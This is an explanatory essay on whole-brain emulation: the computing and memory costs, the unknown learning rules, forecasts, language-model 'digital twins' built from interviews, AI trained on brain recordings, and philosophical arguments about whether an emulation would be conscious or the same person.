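The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* narrows the question to two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point, in which each incoming spike causes a response that rises and fades. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

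For these two kinds of model, the report gives 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. At the same rates, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. These totals are rough, because human and mouse neurons may have different numbers of synapses.

The total also depends on how the program handles the brain's 170 trillion synapses. If it updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, the five-compartment model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. But an average neuron may fire only about once a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, at about 100 operations each time, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The total then falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷, most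 of it for neurons. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, can perform more than five times as many operations a second.

Memory is then the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse, including idle ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Adding variables for long-term plasticity would roughly double that, and storing some numbers less precisely would reduce it. The forum memo's estimate is 3 to 5 petabytes.

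The memo estimates that one emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But a model of 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 such chips. The lower counts assume that modellers can shrink the model to one or two petabytes by deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after losing half or more of its synapses. Some newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so far fewer would be needed even without deleting any synapses.

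| Size of the model | Chips with 80 GB | Cost per hour at $2 a chip | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 | 10,400 |
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 | 17,400 |

Running one emulated person around the clock on the smaller chips would cost between $660 million and $1.1 billion a year. The larger chips would be cheaper overall if they rented for less than $7.20 an hour each, or 3.6 times the price of the smaller ones. At $4 an hour each, they would cost $42,000 to $69,000 an hour in total. One existing machine, El Capitan, could just about hold the model in its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

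The volunteer's emulation could plausibly think at human speed and may be able to run a few times faster, but ten times faster would be difficult. The program has to update the neurons' voltages every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds per step. With 37,500 chips, each one handles about 2.3 million neurons and needs at least 6 microseconds for the arithmetic, which leaves plenty of time for sending spikes between chips. At ten times human speed, the whole step has to fit into 10 microseconds, and a single message across the network can take a microsecond or more. Adding chips would reduce the arithmetic for each one but not the delay in the network.

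Actual simulations have been far slower. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. The largest simulation described in the 2025 report, the Digital Twin Brain by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China, has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips and was 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

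Lu's group had no connectome, so it estimated the connections from brain scans of one of its members, at a resolution of three millimetres. The model had a little over a quarter as many synapses as a human brain. The chips had 224 terabytes of memory in total, so each synapse took up fewer than 5 bytes. The group tuned the model until its activity resembled real brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But such scans average over many thousands of neurons, so a good match is weak evidence that individual neurons behave correctly. The model is a simulation, useful mainly as a test of hardware.

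### The missing rules of learning

The 3 to 5 petabytes include space for long-term plasticity, but nobody knows which rules should govern it. The 2025 report leaves long-term plasticity out of both its models, so its estimates are for emulations whose synapses would not undergo lasting changes.

A frozen emulation of the volunteer would start with the long-term memories the scan had captured. If the model were otherwise accurate, the emulation might recognise a face, understand a sentence and answer a question that drew on old knowledge. Continuing activity and brief changes at the synapses might let it follow a conversation for seconds or minutes. But it could not remember the conversation afterwards, learn a new colleague's name or improve at a task. Operators could reset it before each question and use it for short jobs, but it would begin every job with no knowledge of the last. It might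 also become unstable, because some forms of plasticity help keep neurons from firing too much or too little.

Neuroscientists have proposed rules for how synapses change. In the best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Rules of this kind reproduce many laboratory results, but the simple version fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions depend on several spikes at once or on the calcium entering the cell. Researchers fitted these rules to artificial patterns of stimulation, and it is unclear whether the rules hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

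Learning over hours and days also depends on hormones, sleep, gene activity and the production of new proteins. The equations used to model plasticity mostly omit these factors. The Transmitter describes a conceptual gap between research on the molecules that make a memory last and research on how the brain represents and stores information.

Mistakes in the learning rules could go unnoticed at first. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can impair the formation of new memories in people who can still talk and act. Similarly, an emulated person with slightly wrong learning rules might pass every test on the first day but have a different temperament months later. Testers would need to run the emulation for months to detect this, and they could not compare it with the original person because that person would be dead.

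The forum memo suggests measuring the rules in cultured human neurons. Technicians would grow neurons of a known type from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen way, then fix them after a set time and measure the changes in their molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so technicians could measure each neuron at only one moment and would need many similar cells to follow a change over time. The memo's largely AI-written appendix puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement, so a million measurements would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, which limits how quickly researchers can repeat an experiment. Neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a brain.

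Living slices of human brain would be more realistic. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy tissue to reach a tumour or the source of seizures, and laboratories can keep it alive long enough to stimulate individual cells and record their responses. The slices are less suited to studying changes that take weeks.

Another option is to calculate the rules from chemistry. According to the memo's appendix, one detailed simulation took about 2,400 hours on one processor core to cover ten seconds of activity in only one of a single dendritic spine's signalling pathways. At that rate, simulating an hour would take about 860,000 core-hours, and some changes last much longer than an hour. Experiments look likely to take fewer resources for now, although better algorithms could change this.

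Whichever method researchers use, they may not have to repeat all the work for each person. The rules probably vary less between people than the wiring does, so most of the work would go into the first emulation. Each person's genes would still matter, because they affect the proteins that carry out the rules.

### Forecasts of a first human emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists in their 2024 survey when emulations would first exist. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human emulation, the median dates were 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance. The researchers defined an emulation strictly, as a copy of the brain's internal causal structure whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents chose from a list of years with nothing between 2095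 and 2125, so the 2125 date is less precise than it looks. If that date is right, a patient preserved in 2026 would spend about a century in storage.

Schons expects faster progress. He writes in his essay for Asimov Press that the first human brain could be running on a computer within "the next few decades". His forecast assumes further technical breakthroughs, enormous investment and a shift from scattered academic labs to something more like an industry. His team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025. The emulation he describes would include plasticity, unlike the frozen models costed in the 2025 report, so his date also depends on someone discovering the rules of learning by then.

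His case is strongest for imaging and computing, where researchers have working methods and can calculate how much those methods must improve. It is weaker for learning, where researchers do not yet know what to measure. The survey's respondents may have given more weight to that problem. Many left written comments, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not analyse them in their paper.

The forum memo forecasts that a human emulation is unlikely before AI can do most intellectual work at a human level or better, which it predicts will happen within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It estimates that an emulation would then take at least about a year, or six months if everything worked the first time. AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but it could not make cultured neurons mature in a day or remove the weeks needed to prepare tissue. The estimate assumes about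 $10 billion of equipment and a successful mouse emulation before the human scan. A mouse emulation that failed to learn normally could add years.

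## Copying a person from records instead of brain tissue

Given a record of what a person has said or written, such as an interview or survey answers, a language model can already answer questions roughly as that person would, without a scan of their brain. This behavioural copy is often called a digital twin, a name also used for the models of mouse cortex. Behavioural copies predict people's opinions fairly well on familiar topics. They are much worse at telling one person from another on unfamiliar questions, and a long interview has not helped them predict what someone will do when money is at stake.

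### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours, following a sociologists' script that ranged from the person's life story to their views on policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To copy each person, the team put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

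The copies and the participants then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took the same 44-item personality test. They also played five economic games, with real payments for the participants, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later the participants repeated everything except the interview.

Participants took the survey twice because people are not perfectly consistent. They gave the same answer 81% of the time, and the copies matched the participants' original answers 69% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the second figure divided by the first, not the raw rate of agreement between copies and participants. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points.

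In a 2026 revision, the team repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey items that were too similar to the interview questions. Some of the new copies also received the person's other survey answers.

| Information given to the model | Survey answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Demographics and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
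| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% |

A short interview would have worked nearly as well. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the gain over demographics. The full interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey items and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model relied on what it had learned about people in general.

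The interview copies predicted participants' choices in economic games less accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.28 on average, no better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. The participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on those values under different incentives. This is a serious gap if the aim is a trustworthy copy, because trust depends more on how someone acts than on their opinions.

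Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Tests on new questions

A larger public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. In the first test, copies built from these answers were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, but the test did not include simpler copies for comparison. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and asked each person's copy the same questions.

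The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
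|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences produced no statistically significant improvement in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. The correlation rose to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

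The two measures can diverge because twins' answers can put people in the right order without matching the answers those people gave. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic copies might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both kinds of copy are one point off for each person, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

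The original interview study reported much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality. Peng and colleagues point out that the study correlated each person's scores across questions instead of comparing different people on the same question. A copy can score well on that measure by answering as most people would. If nearly everyone rates themselves more agreeable than neurotic, a copy that does the same will match well whoever it represents.

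Later tests showed the same pattern. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried several models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was around 70%, but most correlations for single items were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks the correlations were within the range expected by chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality predictions, also warns that a low average error is not evidence of individualised behaviour. Its predictions clearly succeeded only for certain traits and models.

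The twins' errors are systematic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. They also showed more trust in other people, more favourable views of technology, more knowledge and better reasoning than the originals' answers. In one vaccine scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused with the five models that have reported figures.

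The revised interview study is more encouraging. Copies built from both interviews and surveys agreed with their originals 73% of the time and with a generic simulation only 64% of the time, so they captured something individual. The team also measured eight distortions, and seven were roughly half as large in these copies as in demographic copies. The eighth, excessive rationality in the games, did not improve.

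The results probably differ partly because the interviews and the General Social Survey cover many of the same themes, while Peng's team often put people in new situations. A better model may also have helped the revised interview study. Peng's team tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement, but the model used in the revised study did not yet exist.

### The diary problem

More records might improve the copies, but one objection applies to any behavioural copy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn to imitate the author's style and express the author's views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

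A model trained on a person's diary makes up details about that person because the diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. Many different inner states could have led the author to write the same words, and training rewards the model only for matching the words.

By a rough calculation, even a perfect record of a lifetime's behaviour would supply only one bit of information for every 10,000 synapses in the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits a second. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce about 17 billion bits, while the brain has 170 trillion synapses. Using the higher rate the paper cites for speech, 39 bits a second, would only quadruple the total.

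The best reply is that a copy doesn't need to get every synapse right, because many arrangements of synapses may produce what is, for practical purposes, the same person. A language model has also learned a great deal about people before it is given the record. The record therefore only needs to contain enough information to distinguish one person from other plausible people, a much smaller set than all possible brains. With enough varied data, the candidates that still fit the record might all behave alike.

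The interview study gives this reply some support, since interviews and surveys together worked better than either alone. But most of one long interview added little, so more of the same kind of record may not help much. Two copies of a person could also agree on everything in the record and differ on something it never tested, just as the fly vision networks did almost equally well with opposite internal preferences. The copies could differ, for example, in how they would use great power, which would be the most important difference for an AI system that had such power.

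Researchers could test the reply while the people being copied are still alive. They would collect increasing amounts of varied records from each volunteer, including interviews, years of messages and observed choices. At each stage, they would use different language models to build several copies of each volunteer. They would then test the copies and the volunteer in situations unlike any in the records, some with real stakes, and ask about events that relatives could confirm. Inventing a memory would count as a failure, but answering "I don't know" would not.

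If the reply is right, the copies should become more like one another and more like the volunteer as the records grow. If they fit the records equally well but keep disagreeing in new situations, the records are compatible with more than one possible person. The copies would also have to predict the volunteer much better than demographic copies do, because language models share tendencies, such as accepting vaccines too readily, that could make the copies agree without matching the volunteer.

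The tests should continue for months or years and include long conversations judged by people who know the volunteer well. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the interview study did neither and measured only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Even if a copy passed, the tests would show only that it was a good simulation.

### Training AI on brain recordings

Brain recordings could narrow the candidates further, because they capture part of the process behind a decision as well as its outcome. Researchers have used them to train AI systems without trying to copy a whole brain or a particular person. Typically, they train a network on an ordinary task, such as labelling images, and penalise it when its internal activity differs from that of a brain responding to the same images.

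The clearest gains are in robustness. An attacker can make an ordinary network label a chihuahua as a microwave by altering the image in ways people cannot see. Mineault and colleagues compiled four studies that used recordings from mice or monkeys to make networks more resistant to such attacks or to other image corruption. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 9% to 37% over the baseline. The largest gains came from adding a fixed first stage modelled on the monkey's primary visual cortex.

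Most of these studies compared their networks with ones that had no special protection. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately altered inputs. To compare this with imitating brain activity, Mineault's team used an already robust network as a stand-in for the brain and trained other networks to match its internal activity. On the smallest dataset, accuracy under attack was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with matching, and 68% with adversarial training. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one percentage point, and about twice as much computing power could provide the same gain. Real brain recordings are noisy, and in a further test on images, adding noise to the internal activity reduced the benefit of matching and eventually removed it.

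More recent work leaves it unclear how closely a network's robustness is related to its similarity to a brain. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) matched networks to seven successive areas of the human visual system and found that the later the area, the more robust the network. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that networks made robust by adversarial training resemble one another but diverge from the monkey visual cortex.

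With language, the gains are mainly in competence. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training speech models on brain scans of people listening to speech raised the models' "brain alignment" by up to 50% and improved their performance on tasks involving meaning. Brain alignment means how well a model's internal activity predicts brain activity, not whether the model shares human values. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that removing brain alignment from language models made them worse at language, and that increasing it made them better than the original models in most settings.

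The one direct attempt to influence language models' moral judgement with brain scans did not work. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on scans of people who had read about various actions and rated how moral or immoral each one was, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about common-sense morality. Mineault and colleagues describe the outcome as a null result, perhaps because there was too little data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording from brain regions involved in valuing things while people judge a model's answers, then using the signals as a reward in training.

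Brain recordings may also be an expensive way to get information that people could just provide themselves. Decoders have extracted about 3 to 7 bits a second from brain scans and about 7 to 13 from implanted electrodes, while behaviour supplies about 10. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis and Pitkow (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to calculate how many ordinary training examples a brain recording could replace. The number depends on how noisy the recording is and how closely the brain activity relates to the task. For learning a person's values, recordings are most likely to be worth the cost if they capture something people cannot or will not report.

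### What each template passes on

A behavioural copy reproduces many of a person's stated opinions, but in unfamiliar situations its behaviour depends largely on the underlying language model. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they copied (0.252). The model's general training may therefore make a copy seem kinder or more sensible than the person it represents. If that training had gone wrong, basing the copy on an interview with a trustworthy person would be a poor safeguard.

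Training models on brain recordings has made them somewhat more resistant to misleading images, though less so than adversarial training does. Nobody has shown that it also gives them human values.

A faithful emulation would preserve much more of a person than a copy made from records, including how they would act in situations the records don't cover, but it would also copy their faults. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and that even choosing someone like Gandhi as the template would not guarantee good behaviour. Identical twins can lead very different lives, and an emulated person would live in circumstances that the original never faced. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected abilities instead, such as robust perception and cooperation. But this requires knowing how the brain produces those abilities, which whole-brain emulation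 was meant to make unnecessary.

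## Whether an emulation would be conscious and the same person

An accurate emulation of a volunteer's brain would talk as the volunteer did, recall the same childhood and perhaps say that it felt fine. Observers would still not know whether it had experiences, or whether the volunteer had survived the scan. Philosophers study the first question by imagining chips that replace a brain's neurons one at a time. This thought experiment gives fair reason to think that a perfect working duplicate of a brain would be conscious, but it is much less clear that a program on an ordinary computer would be such a duplicate. Discussions of survival use cases in which one scan yields two running copies. Theories of survival disagree, and no experiment could show which is right.

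### Functionalism

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another and respond to the world, whatever the parts are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers defines a functional organisation as a set of components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on inputs from outside. He calls two systems "functional isomorphs" if they have the same organisation and are in corresponding states, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to fix how they would behave in any situation.

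This is close to the strict definition of an emulation, in which the states of the brain and the model match up and change under the same rule. Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description is probably detailed enough.

Computational functionalism adds that the organisation that matters for consciousness is a computation, so the right program would be conscious on any computer able to run it. Anyone who expects to be conscious after being uploaded to an ordinary computer has to assume this or something close to it.

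Chalmers argues that, as a law of nature, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as that system. He calls this organisational invariance, but he does not hold that experience is nothing more than function. Like the law of gravity, this law could have been otherwise, so opponents can't refute it just by imagining an unconscious duplicate; they have to show that one could exist in the actual world.

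### The replacement argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument supposes that his law is false and draws out what would follow:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of someone's brain has exactly the same functional organisation but no experiences. Call it Robot.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into Robot by replacing one neuron after another with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Organisation and behaviour would stay the same throughout.
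3. Since the person is conscious and Robot is not, experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at one replacement. No known fundamental law has a jump of that kind, and any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary.
5. It is also unlikely to fade, because a rational person would then be wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.
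6. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about fading. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. The uniforms that used to look bright red and yellow now look pale pink and murky brown to him, and the roar of the crowd has become a distant rumble. Yet Joe still describes vivid colours and complains about the noise. If making a judgement is a matter of how the brain functions, he also *judges* that the colours are vivid. When experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, a person's functioning fades too, but Joe still functions and reasons as well as he ever did.

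A companion argument, "dancing qualia", concerns duplicates that are conscious but have different experiences. Suppose the silicon version sees blue where the person sees red. If the surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the colour by enough to notice. They could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the colour the person sees when looking at an apple, yet the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's case, but according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger of the two.

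Chalmers's replacement argument also applies if the surgeons replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips, then let one of them take over all the others' work with the help of written records. He accepts that this system would have experiences too, as long as the causal pattern survived. Some readers will take that as a reason to look for a faulty premise. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons produce experience even though they seem just as unlikely a source of it.

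The argument does not support the idea that a behavioural copy is conscious, since a language model prompted with an interview of a person does not share that person's inner organisation. It also does not cover a frozen emulation, whose synapses do not change as the original's would have, but this does not prove that a frozen emulation would lack experience. People with severe amnesia are conscious, although their brains still change in ways a frozen emulation's would not.

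### Whether someone could be so wrong about their own mind

In a passage that Chalmers discusses, the philosopher John Searle describes the replacement from the patient's point of view. As the chips go in, the patient's experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. In this account, the patient knows what is happening and isn't mistaken about anything, but has lost control of their speech.

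Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce these new beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are producing the horror. Unless beliefs are independent of what the brain does, Joe cannot be silently panicking. This seems right, so an opponent has to accept that Joe is sincere but wrong about his own experience.

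Several philosophers accept that the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment could fail to notice a change in his experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a replacement that leaves the signals to the front of the brain unchanged. Introspection would then receive no new information, so it wouldn't be absurd for the subject to miss a real change in experience. Psychologists have also found that people often fail to notice large changes in what they see, but these are failures of attention, and Chalmers stipulates that his subject is attending.

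Chalmers anticipates another kind of counterexample, people with brain damage who are blind but insist they can see. He sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because Joe counts as unimpaired only if impairment depends only on functional organisation. If silicon cannot support experience, the process by which Joe reports on his experience is going badly wrong, and it is natural to call that an impairment.

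A sceptic who distrusts Robot's reports of vivid colour has little reason to trust Joe's, because the same organisation produces both sets of reports. The argument is most persuasive to people who already think that a rational mind has reliable access to its own experience, while anyone else can regard Joe as strange but possible.

Mogensen denies that experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. Suppose that a particular experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. The pattern never changes during the replacement, so it never becomes the pattern for a paler experience. But it becomes unclear whether the thing producing the pattern still counts as a brain. Partway through, there is no fact about whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, and he is certainly having no other. He therefore isn't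 mistaking a faded experience for a vivid one, and there is no single chip at which experience stops.

This way of resisting Chalmers's argument implies that for some beings there would be no fact about whether they were conscious at all, which many people find harder to accept than borderline cases of baldness. It also depends on the claim that experience is a brain-wide pattern, which neuroscientists dispute. Mogensen claims only that someone can resist Chalmers's argument, and takes no position on whether silicon duplicates of a brain are possible.

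### Simulated rain and integrated information

Searle's better-known objection is that simulating a process need not produce it. A program that models a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, even if it models every droplet accurately, so his objection applies to emulations as well as to looser simulations.

In a later paper, *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but points out that some properties do carry over to a simulation. A simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer, unlike being wet, is a matter of organisation. The rainstorm example therefore cannot show whether consciousness carries over, but it does show that we can't assume an emulation is conscious just because it is accurate. That conclusion needs a further argument, which the replacement scenario was meant to provide.

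Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and championed by Christof Koch, puts consciousness in the other group. The theory ties experience to physical cause and effect, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes as "what the physical system can do to itself". Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ depends on what the parts could do as well as what they are doing, so even a silent neuron counts. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, classifies the theory as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

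Systems that perform the same function can differ in Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from the theory's literature in which three small systems implement one function and share the same overall dynamics, but have different causal structures and Φ values.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, applied integrated information theory to computers. They analysed pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, where one was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. The two were functionally equivalent but, by the theory's calculations, not equivalent in experience. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by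 simulating each neuron, without reproducing the person's experience. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the reason. A computer as a whole would probably break down into many parts with hardly any causal structure, whatever software it ran. A perfect emulation would then contain at most small fragments of consciousness unrelated to the person.

According to IIT, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Whether a person stayed conscious as chips replaced their neurons could therefore depend on the method. In one method, each chip takes its neuron's place and its physical connections. In another, which Chalmers described in 2014, tiny devices learn to imitate the neurons and then transfer the work by radio to a central computer. Every component would still respond as before, and the person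 would notice nothing, but on IIT the move to the computer would end their experience.

IIT thus contradicts the law Chalmers defends, that abstract organisation fixes experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses neuron replacement to criticise IIT on this point. IIT's supporters have to accept that a person could lose all experience and go on describing it. They can accept this consistently because they never defined experience by its effects on behaviour, but others will want strong independent evidence for IIT first. If IIT is right, a project that wanted its emulated person to be conscious would have to choose its hardware for that purpose, and could not use the graphics chips that look cheapest for running a human brain.

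### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that silicon replacements for neurons could work as described. He draws on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what a neuron does depends on its being a living cell. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through their membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unfeasible number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect a neuron from damaging by-products of its metabolism, so a neuron's firing depends partly on its chemistry. A brain with silicon parts would therefore work differently inside and eventually behave differently, and there would be no reason to expect its experience to stay the same.

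*The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a February 2026 talk in Vienna, uses the example of the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. Planks are few, well defined and easy to separate, so a new plank can do exactly what the old one did. If Cao is right, neurons are much less like planks than the thought experiment requires. The essay also puts the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero", but this comparison can't justify that much confidence.

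Chalmers had considered the possibility that silicon cannot do a neuron's job. In that case, he wrote, no silicon isomorph exists and his law does not apply to silicon. The law could still be true, but it would not reassure the volunteer, who needs an actual emulation to be an isomorph.

This part of the dispute is open to evidence. It again concerns scale separation, or whether there is a level of detail below which the brain's workings matter only in summary. Modellers could add nitric oxide or metabolism to an emulation, but this would take more measurement and computing, and they would need to do it only if the simpler version went wrong. Seth mentions recent mathematical measures of whether a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted from large-scale facts alone. Conventional computers are designed to be predictable in this way, but evolved brains may be only partly so, or not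 at all. Applying such measures to recordings of real brains could help show how detailed an isomorph must be, though not whether it would be conscious.

Seth's own position, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. He thinks metabolism, like digestion, needs particular materials. A computer that simulates a metabolism does not have one, so someone who ties consciousness to metabolism can deny that even an emulation accurate to the molecule is conscious. But this position no longer depends on the difficulty of building a chip that works like a neuron. Its defenders must answer the case of Joe, and their best available answers are that Joe is wrong about his experience or that his case is indeterminate.

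*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, also by Schwitzgebel, similarly distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. One version holds that familiar kinds of computers can't achieve some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. An accurate emulation would be strong evidence against that version, since it would do everything the person did.

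Other published replies to Seth differ on how much of his case to keep. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to base it on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. *Diverse Intelligence* is more sceptical, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

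The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's 2022 article on the prospects of whole-brain emulation is sceptical. He grants that a computational theory of mind makes emulation look feasible in principle, but finds it no more compelling than other remote routes to superintelligence. He is similarly doubtful about immortality, and ends with considerations in favour of a biological theory of consciousness. On such a theory, the silicon brain at the end of the replacement could share the person's whole organisation and still feel nothing.

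### Why the emulation's own word would not settle it

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious cannot favour one theory of consciousness over another when they all predict the same answer. If the original person would have said "Of course I'm conscious", an accurate emulation will say so too. Chalmers expects this, and so would a supporter of IIT or of biological naturalism. The experiment with the switched circuit, which Chalmers thinks might be possible in principle, has the same limitation, because anyone could predict that the subject would report no change.

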